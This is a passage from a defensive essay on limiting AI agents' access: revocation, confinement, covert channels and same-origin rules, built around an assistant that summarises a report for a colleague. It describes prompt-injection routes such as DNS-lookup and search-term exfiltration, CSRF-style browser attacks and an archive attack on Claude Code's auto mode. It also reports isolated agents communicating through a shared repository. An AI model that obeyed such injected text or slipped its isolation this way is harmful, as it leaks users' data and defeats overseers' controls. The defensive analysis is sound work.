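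It is better for A to give B access through a caretaker, like the one Alice put in front of her calendar. B can then share its access with D through a second caretaker, so that A can cut off both B and D, and B can cut off D alone. If D has also received access to X from C, D keeps that access when A cuts off B. None of this is possible if A began by handing out plain copies.

Even capability designers sometimes left revocation out. Yee judged CapDesk against ten guidelines for secure interfaces. It met all but those on letting users see what they had granted and letting them take it back.

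MCP, as described earlier, has no step for returning a scope when a task ends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, still treats task-by-task revocation as a research problem. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls it promising to grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them immediately afterwards, but raises concerns about recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Redell's mechanism doesn't resolve these concerns, because it provides a way to revoke access but no rule for when to do so. The brief also mentions existing controls that let users grant one-time access to sensitive information.

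Some products added revocation later. When an administrator turns off auto mode in Claude Code, sessions already using it now leave it as soon as the new setting reaches them. In earlier versions, a running session kept auto mode until it ended.

The external sandboxes that Willison released with the research lab Prime Radiant in November 2026 have built-in revocation. The agent's code runs in a sandbox and reaches the internet through a proxy, which works much like a caretaker. The proxy can add the real credentials to approved requests, and the user can change the list of permitted hosts while the code is running. The code never holds the credentials, so it retains none when the user removes a host from the list.

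For the first-quarter report, the harness could route both handles through its own switches and turn the switches off after sending the message. If the attacker's paragraph had reached the assistant's long-term memory, the assistant might still obey it a week later, but those handles would no longer work.

### Assume that agents share what they hold

Revoking one agent's access also has to cover any agent that it shared the access with. In an object-capability system, a program can share a reference only with programs it can already reach. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that a designer can stop one program, Alice, from sharing with another, Bob, by making sure that Alice never gets a reference to Bob.

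If Alice can reach Bob, even through other programs, the designer should assume that Bob will be able to use whatever she holds. Forbidding her to pass on a reference would achieve little, because she could still use it on Bob's behalf, as in Miller's example of the password file.

In April 2026 Kris Kowal, the technical lead of the Endo Familiar, gave the corresponding advice to treat all bots as one clique, a group in which every member is connected to every other. On this view, someone who gives one agent access to a mailbox should assume that the others can use it too.

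The advice matters when developers split an agent up to make it safer. Suppose one agent reads the first-quarter report and another has access to the mailbox, so the first can't open the bank's letters itself. If the first agent can send messages to the mail agent, the attacker's paragraph in the report can make it ask for the letters, and the mail agent may treat the request as coming from the user. Two agents that can message each other can together have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, even if neither has all three alone.

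Claude Code does check such messages in auto mode, where a classifier reviews everything the agent sends to another agent through its messaging tool. The classifier is a model that assesses the text, so it could miss a request that looks like ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical for a person to review each output when agents run in parallel, share context and influence one another.

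Kowal's assumption is more pessimistic than the measurements. CapScope's agents could report to one another through the orchestrator, yet giving each its own permissions stopped most of the injections that succeeded under a shared policy. Separate permissions are worth having because each extra step gives an attack another chance to fail. But they are a poor reason to give the group as a whole more authority than its job requires. For Bob's summary, every agent involved could hold the same two handles without adding to what an attacker could do.

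### Watch what isolated programs have in common

Developers often separate agents by running each in its own sandbox. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains why separation is difficult even when the system blocks all unauthorised access. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't report the data to the program's owner.

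Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others use parts of the system that nobody built for communication. The program could encode information in the size of its bill, or vary the computer's speed in a pattern that the owner's program can measure.

One leak needs only permission to open a file for reading. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can signal a 1 by holding the file open and a 0 by leaving it closed. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and learns the bit from whether it succeeds. Two more files act as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other that the owner's program has received it. By repeating this process, the confined program can send a whole document without writing to any file.

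Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop these leaks, but Lampson called this "quite impractical" because almost everything a program does involves the operating system. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. Where a leak is too difficult to close, the designer can at least limit how much information it carries.

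Agents ran into this problem in July 2026, when some that OpenAI had meant to keep fully isolated communicated through a shared software repository (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They needed only their permissions to install software. In Lampson's terms, the repository was a program that every agent called, and it was neither confined nor trustworthy enough to keep them apart. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages would have closed that channel.

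The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, expects the same trouble outside laboratories. Personal agents that run on separate machines still read the same emails, Slack messages and shared documents. If an injection can make one agent pass it on to another, it can spread like a computer worm. For example, the summary in Bob's mailbox might contain the attacker's paragraph, and Bob's assistant might read it.

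A list of approved websites leaves similar gaps. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, describes attacks on several web browsers with built-in agents. In one, the security company had an agent visit an address such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`, which was allowed because Wikipedia was on the approved list. The page didn't exist, but the browser still had to look up the address, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the stolen data in it. In another, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with very unusual words, and an attacker can monitor searches for those words through Google's tools for website owners.

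Anthropic already isolates its agents in several ways. Claude Code's sandbox is separate from its permission modes, so the sandbox limits what a command can reach even after the classifier has approved the command. Cowork, another Anthropic agent, runs in a full virtual machine. Willison praised Anthropic for documenting both these methods and a way to steal data through its own file service, which it had at first missed.

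Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. The assistant in the example needs no general network access, so the harness could run it in a new sandbox with only the two handles, then delete the sandbox. The assistant could still communicate in one way, by sending the message to Bob, and DelegateGuard's proof applies to that message as it does to a public comment.

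### Keep sites and sessions apart

Web browsers face a version of this problem because one browser runs code from many sites that don't trust each other. Their main protection is the same-origin policy, which keeps a script from one origin (roughly, a website's address) from reading another origin's data.

Browsers also had to deal with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank. If the user is logged in there, the browser attaches the bank's cookie, and the bank accepts the request as the user's own. The browser is a confused deputy, and Miller and colleagues had already said that such problems were common on the web.

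Trail of Bits found that agents had reintroduced these vulnerabilities. In one test, a text file on GitHub contained instructions for the agent to visit a site where the user was logged in, find the name in its greeting, put the name into a web address and open that address. The agent's requests carried the user's cookies, so the site showed it the user's page. In another test, a page made the agent open a login link for the attacker's account. The user could then have typed private information into that account. The company didn't name the browsers it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

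Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents. The harness would keep a list of every site and file whose contents had entered the conversation:

| What the conversation contains | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| nothing from any site or file | to any site |
| content from one site | only to that site |
| content from several sites or files | none |

The last row is strict because, once the model has read several sources, nobody can tell which one led to a request. The rule applies taint tracking to a whole session, like Willison's trifecta rule, but lets the agent keep working within a single site.

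The rule would stop the theft of the bank's letters, but it would also block the message to Bob. The report comes from the drive and the email goes through a different service, so the conversation already contains content from one site when the agent needs to contact another. The harness would need an exception for the recipient the user picked. The rule also misses attacks that stay within one site. In another Trail of Bits test, a direct message on Instagram made the agent collect the names of the user's contacts, which it could then have sent to the attacker through Instagram's chat.

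As a simpler measure, Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then can't use the user's accounts unless the user logs in to them in that browser. Some developers already offer a "logged out" mode of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

In 2004, Yee proposed that browsers store login cookies inside bookmarks, so that a user could open a shop's site either logged out or logged in, depending on which bookmark they chose. A user could similarly give an agent the bookmark for the one account they wanted help with, and the agent would visit every other site logged out.

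### The report and Bob, before and after

In a system that applies all five lessons, the user attaches the report and picks Bob as the recipient. The harness creates a handle that reads the report and a handle that sends one message to Bob, each with a switch. It starts a new sandbox with no cookies, no shared storage and no other network access. Any helper the assistant starts runs there too, with the same two handles. After the message is sent, the harness turns off both switches.

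The next table assumes the worst in both cases. The model obeys the attacker's paragraph, and no classifier or person stops it.

| What the attacker wants | With the assistant's present access | With all five lessons |
|---|---|---|
| other files on the drive | every file the user can open | none |
| old emails | the whole mailbox, including the bank's letters | none |
| someone to send data to | any address | Bob, once |
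| other websites | any site, including the user's logged-in accounts | none |
| help from other agents | whatever the agents it can message have access to | helpers with the same two handles |
| access next week | the same as today, if the tokens are still valid | none |
| control over Bob's message | any text the assistant can read or invent | any text from the report, or invented |

The last row hardly improves. The attacker can still make the summary false or add a paragraph aimed at Bob's assistant. The attacker can also send Bob more than the user intended. If the report lists planned redundancies that the user expected a short summary to leave out, the attacker can make the assistant copy the whole list. Both handles permit this, because the assistant needs to read the report and write to Bob. A preview of the message would help if the user reads it.

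### The case for present practice

The present approach lets people work without stopping to grant anything, and it isn't reckless. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did. Still, it suggests that replacing tired human reviewers with a classifier doesn't make agents less safe.

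The company Trajectory Labs also tried each of 72 injections ten times against Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. However, the attacks had been tuned on an older model. They succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with the permission checks turned off, so the test shows very little about how much protection auto mode adds.

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, who had attacked ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, reported an attack tailored to Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80 per cent of the time. It led Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a harmless-looking program, which then loaded a malicious file from the same archive. In a few runs the agent noticed and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked its command. As one of Willison's readers pointed out, the model never followed an instruction from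 the attacker, so a defence against injected instructions wouldn't have helped. Rehberger recommends running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials, which limits the damage whether or not an attack relies on injected instructions.

A stronger argument for broad access is that many tasks are open-ended. A programmer who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't say in advance which files it will need. Yee accepted that search tools and disk utilities need the whole disk, and suggested that users grant this access by installing such programs in a special folder. Giving an agent access to a programming project's folder is a similar compromise, since it grants more than the task will turn out to need but much less than the user's whole account.

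Many services also don't offer narrower permissions. If a mail service has only one permission for sending, the user can't give the assistant a token that only allows sending to Bob. The harness can hold the broad token and give the assistant a narrow handle, as CapSeal's broker does, but somebody has to write one for each service. Trail of Bits says dozens of such tools may be needed, and an agent that depended on them would struggle with an unfamiliar website.

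These arguments don't apply equally to every request. The request about Bob names its file and recipient, so the harness could grant access to exactly those without asking anything further. For the accountant's request, the user will have to judge an address that came from an email. Yee's advice for such cases was to show the relevant fact where the user is already looking, and to interrupt as little as possible. Yee's example was a web form that uses red for the text a user types if the user has never given the receiving site a name. A mail assistant could mark an address in the same way when the user has never written to it.
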